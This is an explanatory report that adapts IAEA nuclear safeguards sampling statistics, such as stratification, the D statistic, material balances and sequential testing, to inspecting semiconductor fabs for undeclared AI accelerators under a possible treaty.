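A random draw from the whole list gives every wafer the same chance of selection, which is wasteful if one wafer could hide forty accelerators and another hardly any. Inspectors can instead sort the list into groups, called strata, and set a sample size for each. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes how the IAEA does this. IAEA inspectors group items that hold similar amounts of nuclear material and respond similarly to measurement, then write one sampling plan per stratum.

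### The IAEA's rule for each stratum

For stratum k, the sample size is

n_k = N_k(1 − β^(x_k/M))

rounded up. N_k is the number of items in the stratum, x_k is the amount that one item could hide, and M is the goal quantity. M/x_k is then the smallest number of items that the operator would have to falsify to take the whole goal quantity from that stratum. The rule is the earlier sample-size formula with M/x_k in place of r, and inspectors apply it to each stratum as if the operator took everything there.

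The 12,000 items of uranium feed from the earlier example are one of seven strata in the IAEA's manual. The goal quantity is 1,500 kilograms and β is 0.05.

| Stratum | Items | Uranium per item (kg) | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed powder | 12,000 | 20 | 470 |
| Finished pellets | 47,760 | 5 | 475 |
| Solid waste | 2,770 | 0.43 | 3 |
| Dirty scrap, start of period | 1,800 | 4 | 15 |
| Grinder sludge, start of period | 800 | 5 | 8 |
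| Dirty scrap, end of period | 1,800 | 4 | 15 |
| Grinder sludge, end of period | 800 | 5 | 8 |

Inspectors examine 994 of the 67,730 items. They check 3.9% of the feed containers but 1% of the pellet containers, because a feed container holds four times as much uranium. When each item holds a small part of the goal quantity, the sampling fraction is almost proportional to x_k, the amount of uranium per item.

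A simpler method is to draw the same percentage from every stratum, which ASTM, the American standards organisation, calls proportional sampling. If inspectors spread the same 994 checks this way, they would examine 1.5% of the items in each stratum. An operator who took the uranium from 75 feed containers would face a 67% chance of detection instead of 95%. Inspectors would have to examine about 2,650 items to restore the 95% chance at a uniform rate.

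The waste stratum holds only 1,200 kilograms, so the operator could not take 1,500 from it. Inspectors still check three containers, since some of the missing uranium could come from there. Scrap and sludge each appear twice because the plant's accounts include stock at the start and end of the period, and the operator could falsify either figure. *INSPECT*, a paper on planning software that the American Pacific Northwest Laboratory wrote for these calculations, divides the accounts into starting stock, receipts, shipments and ending stock, and then divides each into strata, batches and items.

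### When the operator splits the diversion

An operator would probably take the 1,500 kilograms from more than one stratum, and inspectors are less likely to detect the smaller amount missing from each. The manual calculates the overall chance of non-detection for three ways of splitting the total.

| Uranium taken (kg) | Split A | Split B | Split C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed powder | 600 | 400 | 760 |
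| Finished pellets | 600 | 1,000 | 220 |
| Solid waste | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Dirty scrap, start | 80 | 0 | 280 |
| Grinder sludge, start | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Dirty scrap, end | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Grinder sludge, end | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Overall chance of a miss | 0.0443 | 0.0494 | 0.0430 |

In split B, inspectors miss the falsified feed with probability 0.4497, the pellets with probability 0.1355 and the scrap with probability 0.8112. The draws in different strata are independent, so the chance of missing all three is the product of these probabilities, 0.0494.

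The overall chance stays near 0.05 because the amount per item cancels out. If the operator takes M_k from stratum k, he falsifies M_k/x_k items there, and the chance of missing them all is

β_k = (1 − n_k/N_k)^(M_k/x_k)

The rule sets 1 − n_k/N_k equal to β^(x_k/M). Substituting gives

β_k = β^(M_k/M)

Multiplying across the strata adds the exponents. They sum to 1 because the amounts M_k sum to M, so the product is β. Each kilogram taken multiplies the operator's chance of escape by about 0.998, whichever stratum it comes from.

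The results fall below 0.05 partly because inspectors round each sample up. In the waste stratum, for example, they round 2.4 containers up to three. The manual also seems to contain an error, since its sludge figures match containers of 4 kilograms, not the 5 it lists. Using 5 kilograms raises the results for splits A and C to 0.0466 and 0.0485, still below 0.05.

Inspectors who use this rule do not need to guess where the operator would hide the material (a game-theory calculation in the same manual gives almost the same samples). Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, called this a valuable property and kept it in a method that needs smaller samples when measurements are more precise.

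However, splitting can help the operator when the assumptions fail. The derivation assumes that inspectors recognise every falsified item they draw, and that the operator can falsify fractions of an item. Bevill and colleagues dropped both assumptions and searched for the operator's best split. In their example of an enrichment plant, with invented but realistic figures, the chance of detecting a diversion from a single stratum was at least 13.2%. By taking about 80% of the goal quantity from enriched uranium and the rest from depleted uranium, the operator could cut it to 11.2%. The 80% is just under what one enriched cylinder holds, so the operator needs to falsify only one.

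In one plutonium example, the samples gave at least a 90.8% chance of detection in each of four strata, but the split across strata that best evaded detection lowered the overall chance to 84.6%. The search method can only overestimate this minimum, so the true figure may be lower. Inspectors who need 90% overall may have to aim higher in each stratum.

### Weighting a wafer by what it could conceal

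Nobody appears to have applied the stratum rule to a chip fab, so its use here is extrapolated from the nuclear case. The wafer counts below are invented for illustration.

In the uranium example, x_k is the amount the operator declares for each item, because he cheats by removing material and can't remove more than the declared amount. A fab operator might instead cheat by making accelerators he doesn't declare, so a wafer listed as phone processors could contain perhaps 42 accelerators. If inspectors set x_k to the declared number of accelerators, which is zero for phone wafers, they would sample none of those wafers, and the operator could hide all his undeclared accelerators there.

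For a fab, x_k should therefore be the largest number of undeclared accelerators that the wafer could hold. A phone wafer on a process that can also make accelerators then has the same weight as an accelerator wafer. (If an agreement capped only the number of accelerators and didn't care about the design, a declared accelerator wafer would weigh less, since it could hide only the working dies that the operator reported as failures.)

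Suppose two-thirds of the 90,000 wafers in the example fab are on a leading-edge process and the rest are on an older one. Suppose also that an accelerator made on the older process does about a tenth of the work of a current one, so that a wafer of them counts as four. With a goal quantity of 5,000 accelerators and β of 0.05, the samples are:

| Group | Wafers | Accelerators one wafer could hide | Sample |
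|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processors, leading-edge process | 45,000 | 42 | 1,119 |
| Accelerators, leading-edge process | 15,000 | 42 | 373 |
| Other chips, older process | 30,000 | 4 | 72 |

The total is 1,564 wafers. Sampling every wafer at the leading-edge rate would take 2,237.

The saving depends on the goal quantity. If the goal were 16 accelerators, one leading-edge wafer could hold all of them, and inspectors would have to check 95% of the first two groups and about 53% of the older wafers.

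The weight of 42 depends on the yield. If inspectors assumed that all 60 dies on a wafer might work, they would have to examine 3.5% of leading-edge wafers instead of 2.5%. Small dies could raise the weight further. A wafer holds roughly 300 dies of 200 square millimetres, and small dies are less likely to contain a defect. If each accelerator used four of these dies, a simple yield model would give about 70 accelerators per wafer, which would raise the sampling fraction to 4.1%.

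Scrap would need much more attention than it gets in the uranium plant. A container of uranium waste holds very little uranium, so checking three of 2,770 containers is enough. But a wafer that the operator reports as ruined could be good, so it should have the full weight of 42 until inspectors see the pieces.

Reporting a working die as a reject can hide only one accelerator. If 1,000 accelerator wafers produced 24,000 reported rejects, inspectors following the rule would retest 15 of those rejects, or 13 with the manual's closer approximation.

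### Product, process route or tool set

Grouping wafers by product, the most obvious method, relies on the product label, which is the entry most likely to be false. The US Bureau of Industry and Security described a similar problem with chip designers in its 2025 chip export rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. It warned that companies could misstate a chip's performance to the fab that makes it, and that contracts could prevent the fab from analysing the design file. It also warned that someone else could later package modest-looking dies into a product above the legal limit. The bureau preferred to rely on the process generation, which the fab can verify immediately, and on the number of transistors.

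The rule also sets a precedent for classifying chips by what they could be. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, it presumes that the chips it covers are controlled AI chips unless the exporter shows otherwise. One way is for a fab that packages the chip outside certain countries to attest that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

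The American rule is a weaker precedent for a treaty than it looks, because it relies on the fab to check its customers. Under a treaty, the fab itself would be under suspicion, so inspectors would need to determine the process generation without taking the operator's word for it.

Grouping by product is still useful because inspectors need the right reference die to compare with each sample. But it doesn't reduce the number of wafers they have to draw, because all products on the same process have the same weight. Rounding can increase the number slightly. Treating the 60,000 leading-edge wafers as one group takes about 1,490 samples, while splitting them evenly into 200 products takes 1,600.

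Inspectors could also group wafers by process route, the sequence of steps that the production software assigns to each lot. The route shows whether a lot is being made into chips that could be accelerators. However, the operator keeps this record and can change it while the lot is in production.

A tool set is harder to falsify because it consists of physical machines. The most advanced processes print their finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, and a fab has relatively few of these. Inspectors could put their own counters and cameras on the scanners and give a low sampling weight to finished wafers that never went through one. They could not give a low weight to unfinished wafers on the same basis, since those may not have reached a scanner yet.

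The use of EUV scanners would not reliably identify advanced chips at every fab. SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips without them by exposing the finest layers several times on older machines. Those machines also print ordinary layers on many other products, so inspectors at such a fab would have to track how many times each wafer went through them, and at which steps.

### A wafer in the wrong group

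Stratification gives the operator an incentive to put mislabelled wafers in the group that inspectors sample least. In the example fab, an operator who made 5,000 accelerators on the leading-edge process could list the 120 wafers that hold them as older-process chips. Inspectors examine only 72 of the 30,000 wafers in that group, so their chance of drawing a mislabelled one falls from 95% to about 25%. Listing a wafer in a group with too high a weight only gives inspectors some extra work.

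The low weight is therefore safe only if inspectors can check that wafers belong in the group. They could measure the spacing of a wafer's finest lines under a microscope, which would distinguish an older process from a leading-edge one without identifying the product. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 120 misplaced wafers, they would have to check 746 wafers from the older group this way, but would still need to fully examine only 72. Stratification saves effort here only if the quick check takes much less work than the full examination.

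Scanner counters alone would probably not reveal the misplaced wafers. If 120 extra wafers went through the EUV scanners alongside 60,000 declared ones, they would add 0.2% to the exposure count. An operator could attribute the excess to repeated exposures, since fabs routinely strip and redo faulty ones.

Items in a group can also differ for legitimate reasons. The rule treats all items in a stratum as equal, but Jaech and Donoho (1989) say in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that this is generally untrue to some extent. Inspectors in a fab could allow for this by giving every wafer in a group the weight of the wafer that could be used to hide the most. They would also need the operator to commit to the grouping before the draw, so that he could not move a selected wafer to a group with a more lenient test.

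## Measuring small falsifications in declared production figures

An operator can label every wafer correctly and still underreport how many working dies it makes. In 90 days the example fab finishes about 15,000 accelerator wafers with 42 working dies each, or 630,000 dies. If the operator reports 1% fewer, 6,300 accelerators go unrecorded, which is more than the 5,000-chip goal quantity. To do this, the operator only has to report 41 working dies instead of 42 on about two wafers in five, and on any one wafer the missing die looks like ordinary yield loss.

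### Gross, partial and bias defects

Nuclear inspectors sort falsified items by how much of the declared material is missing. An item with a gross defect is missing all or nearly all of it, one with a partial defect is missing a sizeable part, and one with a bias defect is missing so little that ordinary measurement error can hide it. The table shows how an operator could use each kind of defect to take 1,500 kilograms of uranium from the 12,000 feed containers in the earlier example. The sample sizes come from the IAEA's 1982 manual and give a 95% chance of detection.

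| Defect | What the operator does | Suitable test | Containers to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | Empties 75 containers | Quick check of each container | 470 |
| Partial | Takes 4 kg from each of 375 | Accurate measurement of each container | 96 |
| Bias | Takes 125 g from each of 12,000 | Accurate measurements, averaged | 8, plus 32 items in other strata |

The middle row depends on how good the quick check is. If an instrument has a 5% error, the manual assumes that it misses any shortfall smaller than four times that, or 20%. An operator who knows this will take just under 4 kilograms from each container, and will have to falsify 375 containers instead of 75. Inspectors are more likely to hit one of 375, so they need fewer accurate measurements. The formula is the stratum rule with one change:

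n = N(1 − β^(γx/M))

where γ is the largest share of an item that can go missing without the quick check revealing it. Jaech, in *Sample Size Determination for the Variables Tester in the Attributes Mode*, sets out its basis. A cruder check makes more work for the accurate instrument. If inspectors only tip each container to feel its weight, the manual puts γ at 0.5, and the 96 accurate measurements become 238.

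Inspectors take a variables measurement of each item but use the result only to decide whether the item passes. The IAEA's glossary calls this a variables test in attribute mode. Bevill and colleagues give the IAEA's rule, which is to flag an item if its measurement is more than three standard deviations from the declared value. (The standard deviation measures scatter, and about two-thirds of readings fall within one standard deviation of their average.) In planning, they assume that the operator will falsify whichever number of items gives the lowest chance of detection. That chance can rise and fall as the number grows, so they calculate it for many numbers and plan for the lowest.

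In a fab, the accurate measurement would be a retest of a whole wafer, in which inspectors count the working dies and compare their count with the operator's. Suppose that when operators report honestly, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of 5%, or about two dies. With a limit of three standard deviations, inspectors would flag differences of more than about six dies. If an operator reports 36 working dies instead of 42, the difference is almost exactly at the limit, and inspectors would flag a little under half of such wafers. If the operator reports 41, they would flag almost none.

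### Averaging the differences

To find a bias defect, inspectors have to combine the small differences from many items. They do this with the difference statistic, D:

D = N × (sum of (O_j − I_j)) / n

D is the average gap between the operator's and the inspector's figures, scaled up to the whole stratum: D = (N/n) Σ(O_j − I_j), where O_j is the operator's figure for item j, I_j is the inspector's, n is the number of items measured and N is the number in the stratum. If the operator's counts of working dies average 0.42 per wafer below the inspector's in a stratum of 15,000 wafers, D is −6,300 dies.

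Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel. If single comparisons scatter by 5%, the average of n comparisons scatters by 5%/√n. Inspectors need an alarm level that an honest operator's average would cross only 5% of the time, which is 1.645 standard deviations from zero. To miss a real 1% shift only 5% of the time, the alarm level must also be 1.645 standard deviations short of 1%. The two distances add up to 3.29 standard deviations, so

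3.29 × 5%/√n = 1%

and n is (3.29 × 5)², or 271 wafers. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, use the same multiple, rounded to 3.3. The IAEA's glossary gives 1% as a typical false alarm probability, and at that level the sample grows to 395.

Checking the same 271 wafers one at a time would do little to detect small falsifications. The three-standard-deviation rule would flag at least one wafer 50% of the time if the operator had falsified every count by 1%, and 31% of the time if the operator were honest.

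The figure of 271 assumes that the operator shades every wafer equally. The IAEA's manual says D is the best possible statistic for that case. If the operator shades some wafers heavily and others not at all, the average varies more because it also depends on which wafers inspectors draw. The manual suggests allowing for up to four times the random variance (the square of the standard deviation) when an operator cheats, which would raise the sample from 271 to 609. In one of the manual's examples, the allowance raises the number of measurements from 15 to 37. Sanborn called any such allowance problematic because the cheat controls how uneven the falsification is.

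### Why more measurements stop helping

Some errors affect every comparison in the same direction. The inspectors' tester might run slightly cooler than the operator's, or its probes might make better contact, so that it passes a few more dies on every wafer. Statisticians call this a systematic error, and it does not cancel when inspectors average. Burr and colleagues give the variance of D, for items of similar size, as

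σ_D² = N²(σ_R²/n + σ_S²)

where σ_R is the random scatter of one comparison and σ_S is the typical size of the systematic error. Only the random part shrinks as n grows. Franklin (1984), in *The Sampling Distribution of the D Statistic*, splits the variance differently, into one part that comes from checking only some of the items and another from the inspectors' measurement error. Checking every wafer would remove the first part and leave the second.

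The next table shows the chance of detecting a 1% shift, with 5% scatter and 5% false alarms.

| Wafers compared | No systematic error | Systematic error of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 41% |
| 271 | 95% | 53% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 60% |
| No limit | 100% | 64% |

With unlimited comparisons, inspectors would know the exact average gap between the two sets of counts, but not how much of it came from the testers and how much from the operator. To keep false alarms at 5%, they have to tolerate any gap up to 1.645 × 0.5%, or 0.82%. If the operator hides 1%, inspectors will miss it whenever the testers differ by 0.18% or more in the direction that narrows the gap, which happens 36% of the time. The chance of detection is therefore at most 64%, and it falls to 37% if the false alarm rate is set at 1%.

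To detect a 1% shift with 95% probability, inspectors need a systematic error below 0.30%, even with unlimited measurements. If the error stays at 0.5%, the smallest diversion they could reliably detect is about 10,400 accelerators per quarter, twice the goal quantity. A fab with twice the output could hide twice as many accelerators, because the systematic error is proportional to output.

Nuclear plants face the same limit. In a worked example from the IAEA's manual, a plutonium plant has a systematic error of 4.9 kilograms against a goal quantity of 8 kilograms, and inspectors would miss about half of diversions of that size however many items they measured. Another example compares a shipper's and a receiver's figures for 22 uranium cylinders. The totals differ by 3.48 pounds out of 2,116, with a standard deviation of 3.82 pounds, so measurement error could easily explain the gap. Errors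 common to all 22 cylinders account for about 59% of the variance, and laboratory analyses that each covered several cylinders account for 41%. Random error in weighing individual cylinders contributes less than half a per cent, so weighing them again would barely reduce the uncertainty.

Using several independent instruments reduces the systematic error. In the manual's uranium plant, sending samples to four laboratories instead of one cuts the variance due to differences between laboratories by more than half. If the fab's whole 0.5% systematic error came from the inspectors' tester, spreading the wafers over four testers with unrelated errors would reduce it to 0.25%, and about 840 comparisons would then give a 95% chance of detection. But the operator's tester also has an error, which inspectors cannot reduce by using more testers of their own.

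Inspectors also have to know how large the measurement errors are, which the IAEA estimates from earlier inspections. In simulations by Burr and colleagues, four earlier pairs of measurements were too few to give a useful estimate of the scatter in D. Burr and colleagues considered 30 to 50 pairs, spread over three to five inspection periods, achievable with reasonable resources. A new fab agreement would start with none. If inspectors treated the average gap from the first few visits as the normal difference between the testers and subtracted it from later results, they would miss an operator who had slightly falsified the figures from the first day. They could avoid this by running reference wafers, whose working dies both sides had already agreed on, through both testers.

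### A balance of wafers

D compares measurements of individual items. Inspectors can also check whether the operator's totals add up. Nuclear accountants calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF, as opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, minus closing stock. For a fab, this becomes

MUF = wafers in process at the start + wafers started − wafers finished − wafers scrapped − wafers in process at the end

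Suppose the example fab has 90,000 wafers in process at both the start and end of a quarter. During the quarter it starts 90,000 wafers, scraps 1,800 and finishes 88,200, so material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. If the operator diverts 120 finished wafers, enough for about 5,000 accelerators, and changes no other records, it declares 88,080 finished wafers and MUF is 120.

Wafers are easier to account for exactly than uranium because they come in whole numbers. Uranium plants weigh and analyse their material, so material unaccounted for (MUF) is rarely exactly zero even when nothing is missing, and in the manual's uranium plant its standard deviation is 212 kilograms. An honest fab's books should balance exactly unless someone makes a clerical error. An operator is therefore unlikely to leave a gap of 120 wafers and will falsify another entry to close it, most easily by reporting 1,920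 wafers as scrapped.

MUF is then zero again, and inspectors have to check the entries themselves. The IAEA combines the two statistics as MUF − D. Here D is the sum of the differences between the operator's figures and the inspectors' (operator minus inspector), added for opening stock and receipts and subtracted for shipments and closing stock. If inspectors establish that only 1,800 wafers were scrapped, the operator's figure is 120 too high, D is −120, and MUF − D is 120. This figure shows the diversion whether the operator left a gap in the books, disguised it, or did some of each.

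A small shift in a total can also appear as gross defects in the entries behind it. The scrap rate in the example rises only from 2.0% to 2.1%, but 120 of the 1,920 scrap entries have no matching broken wafer. If the agreement required the fab to keep the pieces, inspectors could draw 48 entries, ask to see each wafer, and have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. An operator might break 120 cheap test wafers to cover the false entries, so inspectors would also have to check the pattern on the pieces.

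Dies need their own balance because reporting good dies as scrap at wafer test leaves the wafer count unchanged. The 15,000 accelerator wafers carry 900,000 dies, which the operator sorts into 630,000 working dies and 270,000 rejects. The operator can't falsify the total, which follows from the wafer and die sizes, but can move 6,300 good dies into the reject column. If true rejects always failed a second test, inspectors would need to retest only 132 declared rejects for a 95% chance of finding a good die, which is far less work than retesting 271 whole wafers.

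Some honestly declared rejects are borderline and would pass if retested. If one in a hundred did so, a single pass would not prove falsification, and inspectors would have to count passes. To keep both false alarms and misses below 5%, they would need about 450 retests, with the alarm set at nine passes. They would also need to know that 1% of honest rejects pass on retest. If the rate were 2%, an honest operator's rejects would produce nine passes on average, enough to trigger the alarm.

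The operator could also set the test limits too strictly, so that good dies fail both the original test and any retest that uses the same limits. Inspectors would therefore need their own limits, based on what the chip must do to be useful, unless they watched the fab destroy every reject.

### Using both tests on the same measurements

Item-by-item tests and D need the same raw data, so inspectors can apply both to one sample. The next table shows the chance of detection with 271 wafer comparisons for four ways of hiding 1% of the working dies, assuming 5% scatter and no systematic error. The item limit is four standard deviations because three would cause too many false alarms in a sample this large.

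| How the operator hides 1% | Item-by-item test | D |
|---|---|---|
| Every wafer short by 1% | 2% | 95% |
| One wafer in 10 short by 10% | 46% | 92% |
| One wafer in 25 short by 25% | Over 99% | 88% |
| One wafer in 100 reported as having no working dies | 93% | 76% |

With either test alone, the operator can choose a method that is more likely to escape detection. Using both tests gives at least a 92% chance of detection in every row and raises the false alarm rate only from 5% to about 6%.

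The IAEA's sampling plans assume item-by-item tests, in which any difference above a threshold triggers an investigation. In *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans*, Krieger and Avenhaus (2019) compared these tests with the D statistic alone and with a combination of the two. Because D is better at detecting bias defects, Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023) examined in *The effectiveness of sampling plans* whether adding it would let the IAEA measure fewer items for the same detection probability.

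In the fab example, if the operator understates one wafer in ten by 10%, an item-by-item test needs about 1,300 comparisons for 95% detection, while the D statistic needs about 320. This advantage depends on having no systematic error. A systematic error of 0.5% cuts the detection probability in the top row of the table from 95% to 53%, and the item-by-item test can't make up for the loss. An operator who knew about the error would understate every wafer slightly.

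### What inspectors could measure for themselves

D is useful only if the inspectors' figure doesn't come from the operator. Nobody appears to have published a wafer balance for verification, so what follows is a judgement based on how fabs work.

Wafer starts are among the easiest figures to check. A few companies make 300-millimetre blanks, and inspectors could compare their delivery records with the fab's. They would need to allow for test wafers, which a fab can strip, polish and use again. Exposure counters on the lithography machines would provide a second, less exact check.

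Inspectors could count the boxes in process and weigh a box to find out how many wafers it holds, since a wafer weighs about 130 grams. They could also weigh scrap. The 1,920 wafers declared as scrap should weigh about 250 kilograms, and if 120 were missing, the pile would be almost 16 kilograms short. But weighing can't distinguish an accelerator wafer from a dummy.

The number of working dies is the hardest declared figure to measure independently. Inspectors would need their own tester and probes, and a test program, which the chip's designer will probably regard as confidential. If they used the operator's equipment and program, they would only reproduce the operator's figure. Reference wafers would help too, because the inspectors would know how many dies should pass. Those wafers would have to be indistinguishable from ordinary ones, or the operator could switch to honest settings whenever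 one arrived.

Later production stages leave records at other companies. A packaging plant counts the dies it receives, so inspectors could compare its count with the fab's figure, much as nuclear inspectors compare shippers' and receivers' figures. Each accelerator also needs a fixed number of HBM stacks. If a design used eight, the 6,300 hidden accelerators would need 50,400 stacks, and a diverter would have to obtain them without the purchase appearing in the memory makers' sales records.

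## Sequential sampling when each analysis destroys a chip

Counting working dies doesn't show what circuits they contain, so inspectors have to take an accelerator chip apart to check that it matches its approved design. The sampling plans described so far fix the number of items in advance. When each analysis takes days or weeks and destroys a chip, inspectors would rather use sequential sampling, examining items one at a time and stopping once they have learned enough.

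### What one analysis takes

*Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes how to take apart a chip made on a 10-nanometre process. Engineers grind away the back of the chip until less than 5 micrometres of silicon remains, then remove the rest with a reactive gas. An argon ion beam strips the wiring one layer at a time, and the engineers use the ultraviolet light it produces to judge when to stop. They image each layer with a scanning electron microscope and stitch the images together. An industry roadmap for failure analysis lists full-chip delayering of this kind as a significant challenge.

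Equipment for hardware reverse engineering costs millions of dollars, according to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on the subject. Engineers often begin by destroying one chip to make a cross-section that shows how thick each layer is, and perfect results require several copies of the same chip. Only four of the papers cover the FinFET transistors that chipmakers adopted around 2012, and none covers the gate-all-around transistors that followed about ten years later. National security laboratories may be well ahead of the published work.

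*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, gives the best evidence on how long imaging takes. It compared four real chips with their design files. One group made ten small changes to each design file, and another looked for the mismatches in microscope images of each chip's lowest layer. The second group found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three on the most advanced chip, which was made on a 28-nanometre process. Imaging one or two square millimetres took 23 to 53 hours per chip. At the 28-nanometre chip's rate of 36 hours for 0.96 square millimetres, imaging one layer of an 800-square-millimetre accelerator would take more than three years. Purpose-built microscopes are faster, and inspectors who only want to recognise the product could image a small patch, but a one-square-millimetre patch would miss almost any local change elsewhere on the die.

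Prices are harder to find. ReversePCB's *Professional IC Reverse Engineering & Technical Analysis*, a vendor's sales page, quotes two to twelve weeks to recover a chip's full circuit. Its prices start at about $5,000 for a basic structural analysis and at $50,000 for full extraction on advanced processes. The page doesn't state whether the firm has ever handled a leading-edge accelerator, so $50,000 is probably a minimum for one. At that price, 299 analyses would cost about $15 million, on top of the $6 million to $8 million for the wafers.

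Costs like these would be prohibitive for routine checks on chips already in use. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) estimates that inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 of 2.5 billion chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation. Its cost estimate assumes each examination idles 100 chips for a day. If each examination cost $50,000 instead, the yearly total would be $2.9 billion to $29 billion.

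### Stopping at the first confirmed find

Under a zero-acceptance plan, one confirmed mislabelled item settles the matter, so inspectors can analyse their sample in random order and stop there. The chance of detection doesn't change, because they would have found the same item by finishing. If a share p of a long list is mislabelled and the full sample is n, the average number of analyses is

(1 − (1 − p)^n) / p

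If 1% of items are mislabelled, inspectors who follow the earlier 299-item plan but stop at the first mislabelled item analyse 95 on average. The proportional saving is similar in the hardest case so far, five mislabelled lots among 3,600. The full sample there is 1,623 lots, but inspectors who stop at the first find would analyse 584 on average.

An honest fab still needs all 299 analyses. No other stopping rule can reduce that number without weakening detection, because a fab with 1% of its chips mislabelled would pass any shorter series of analyses more than 5% of the time.

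Analysing one chip at a time is also slow. If each analysis took two weeks, 299 in a row would take more than eleven years, so laboratories would have to work in parallel. If 1% of a fab's chips were mislabelled, inspectors working in batches of 50 would analyse about 120 chips on average instead of 95, but they would finish in at most six rounds.

Inspectors who stop at the first find learn very little about the size of the violation. If that find comes at the 95th analysis, the mislabelled share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 4%. In a fab with 3,600 lots, that is between one lot and about 140. To estimate the scale, they would have to keep sampling.

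### Confirming a find before acting on it

A test that wrongly flags one correctly labelled item in 1,000 would have a 26% chance (1 − 0.999^299) of producing at least one false alarm over 299 such items. To keep that chance below 5%, it could wrongly flag no more than about one such item in 5,800.

Comparing circuits cell by cell is currently much less accurate than this. A cell is a small block of transistors that performs one logical operation. In the study by Puschner and colleagues, the software flagged unaltered cells on all four chips, with 136, 6, 15 and 360 false flags. Counting any flagged cell as a mismatch would have given a false alarm on every chip. The rate per cell was low, but at the 28-nanometre chip's rate, a chip with a billion cells would have around 245,000 false flags. Someone has to look at the flagged cells before inspectors can call the chip a mismatch.

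Dust and debris caused 161 of the false flags, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) warns that on the smallest chip a single speck can hide a whole row of cells. Inspectors could check such a flag by analysing another die from the same wafer, if they had kept the rest of the wafer under seal. If each analysis wrongly flags one die in 1,000 and the errors are independent, requiring a second die to confirm each flag cuts the chance of at least one false alarm in 299 items from 26% to about 0.03%.

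Confirmation makes detection slightly harder, because a mislabelled wafer now has to fail two analyses. If the second analysis detects a true mismatch 90% of the time, the sample has to rise from 299 to 332. Analysing a second die also doesn't correct an error that affects both analyses, such as an out-of-date design file. A different laboratory should therefore do the confirmation, using a reference die as well as the design file.

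### Wald's test

Inspectors could accept that an honest fab will have a few flags, rather than investigate each one. They would then need a rule for telling a low rate of flags from a high one. The statistician Abraham Wald devised such a rule, the sequential probability ratio test.

Let p₀ be the share of items that an honest fab would have flagged, and p₁ the share at which the plan must detect a violation. After each analysis, inspectors calculate how much more probable the results so far would be at p₁ than at p₀. With k flagged items and c clean ones, this ratio is

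L = (p₁/p₀)^k × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^c

They stop and declare a violation if L reaches an upper limit A, and clear the fab if L falls to a lower limit B.

Wald derived the limits from the error rates α, the chance of a false alarm, and β, the chance of a miss. Every sequence of results that ends at the upper limit is at least A times as probable at p₁ as at p₀. Together, these sequences have probability 1 − β at p₁ and α at p₀, so 1 − β is at least A × α, and A can be no more than (1 − β)/α. The same reasoning at the lower limit shows that B can be no less than β/(1 − α). Wald used these two bounds as the limits. The actual error rates differ a little from α and β because the ratio usually passes a limit instead of landing exactly on it.

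Suppose p₀ is 0.1%, p₁ is 1%, and both error rates are 5%. Then A is 19 and B is 1/19. Each flagged item multiplies the ratio by 10, and each clean one multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. It takes 326 clean results in a row to bring the ratio down to 1/19. One flag can't end the test because 10 is less than 19, but two early flags can.

| Flagged items so far | Violation declared if the latest flag comes by analysis | Fab cleared at analysis |
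|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 326 |
| 1 | Never | 581 |
| 2 | 185 | 837 |
| 3 | 440 | 1,092 |

A fab whose true rate is 0.1% has a 72% chance of clearing at the first opportunity. A single flag adds 255 analyses to the inspection.

Stopping at the first flagged item is a special case of Wald's sequential test. If an honest fab never has a flagged item, then p₀ and α are both zero, one flag makes the likelihood ratio infinite, and it takes 299 clean results to reach the lower limit.

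According to ISO (2006), the international standards body, the sequential plan has the smallest average sample among plans with similar statistical properties. *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, from the British standards body BSI, requires defects to occur independently. It adds that when the plan covers a single isolated batch, the batch should be large and the expected defect rate well below 10%. Wafers from one lot would break the independence condition, so inspectors would need to take each wafer from a different lot.

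The sequential test's weak point is that inspectors must know in advance p₀, the rate at which an analysis wrongly flags a correct chip. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 0.1%, they would need 2,995 clean results on chips known to be correct, ten times the sample they are trying to shorten. If they assumed 0.1% and the true rate was 0.4%, the sequential test would decide against an honest fab more than 40% of the time. Confirming each flag on a second die is probably a better use of limited analyses.

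### Drawing a second sample only when needed

Double sampling is a simpler version of the same idea, with at most two rounds. Los Alamos developed such plans for its stocks of nuclear material, to reduce inspection work and its staff's exposure to radiation. *Special Nuclear Material Inventory Sampling Plans* (Vaccaro and Goldman, 1987) gives an example with 2,000 items, where the plan should rarely reject an inventory with 2% defective items and should reject one with 7% defective at least 80% of the time.

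With a single sample, inspectors would check 94 items and reject the inventory if they found five or more defects. Under the double plan, they first check 47 items, accept the inventory if they find at most one defect, and reject it if they find four or more. If they find two or three, they check 61 more items and accept if the total is at most four defects. They check 60.9 items on average, 35% fewer than with the single sample, but 108 when they need the second round. If inspectors know that a typical inventory has only 1% defective items, a different plan lowers the average to 48.6.

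Much of that saving comes from tolerating defects. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2022), which recommends two-stage plans where inspection is expensive, allows acceptance after the first round only if that round contains no defects. For a fab, the first round would still need at least 299 items. Double sampling can therefore help only when an honest fab produces flags.

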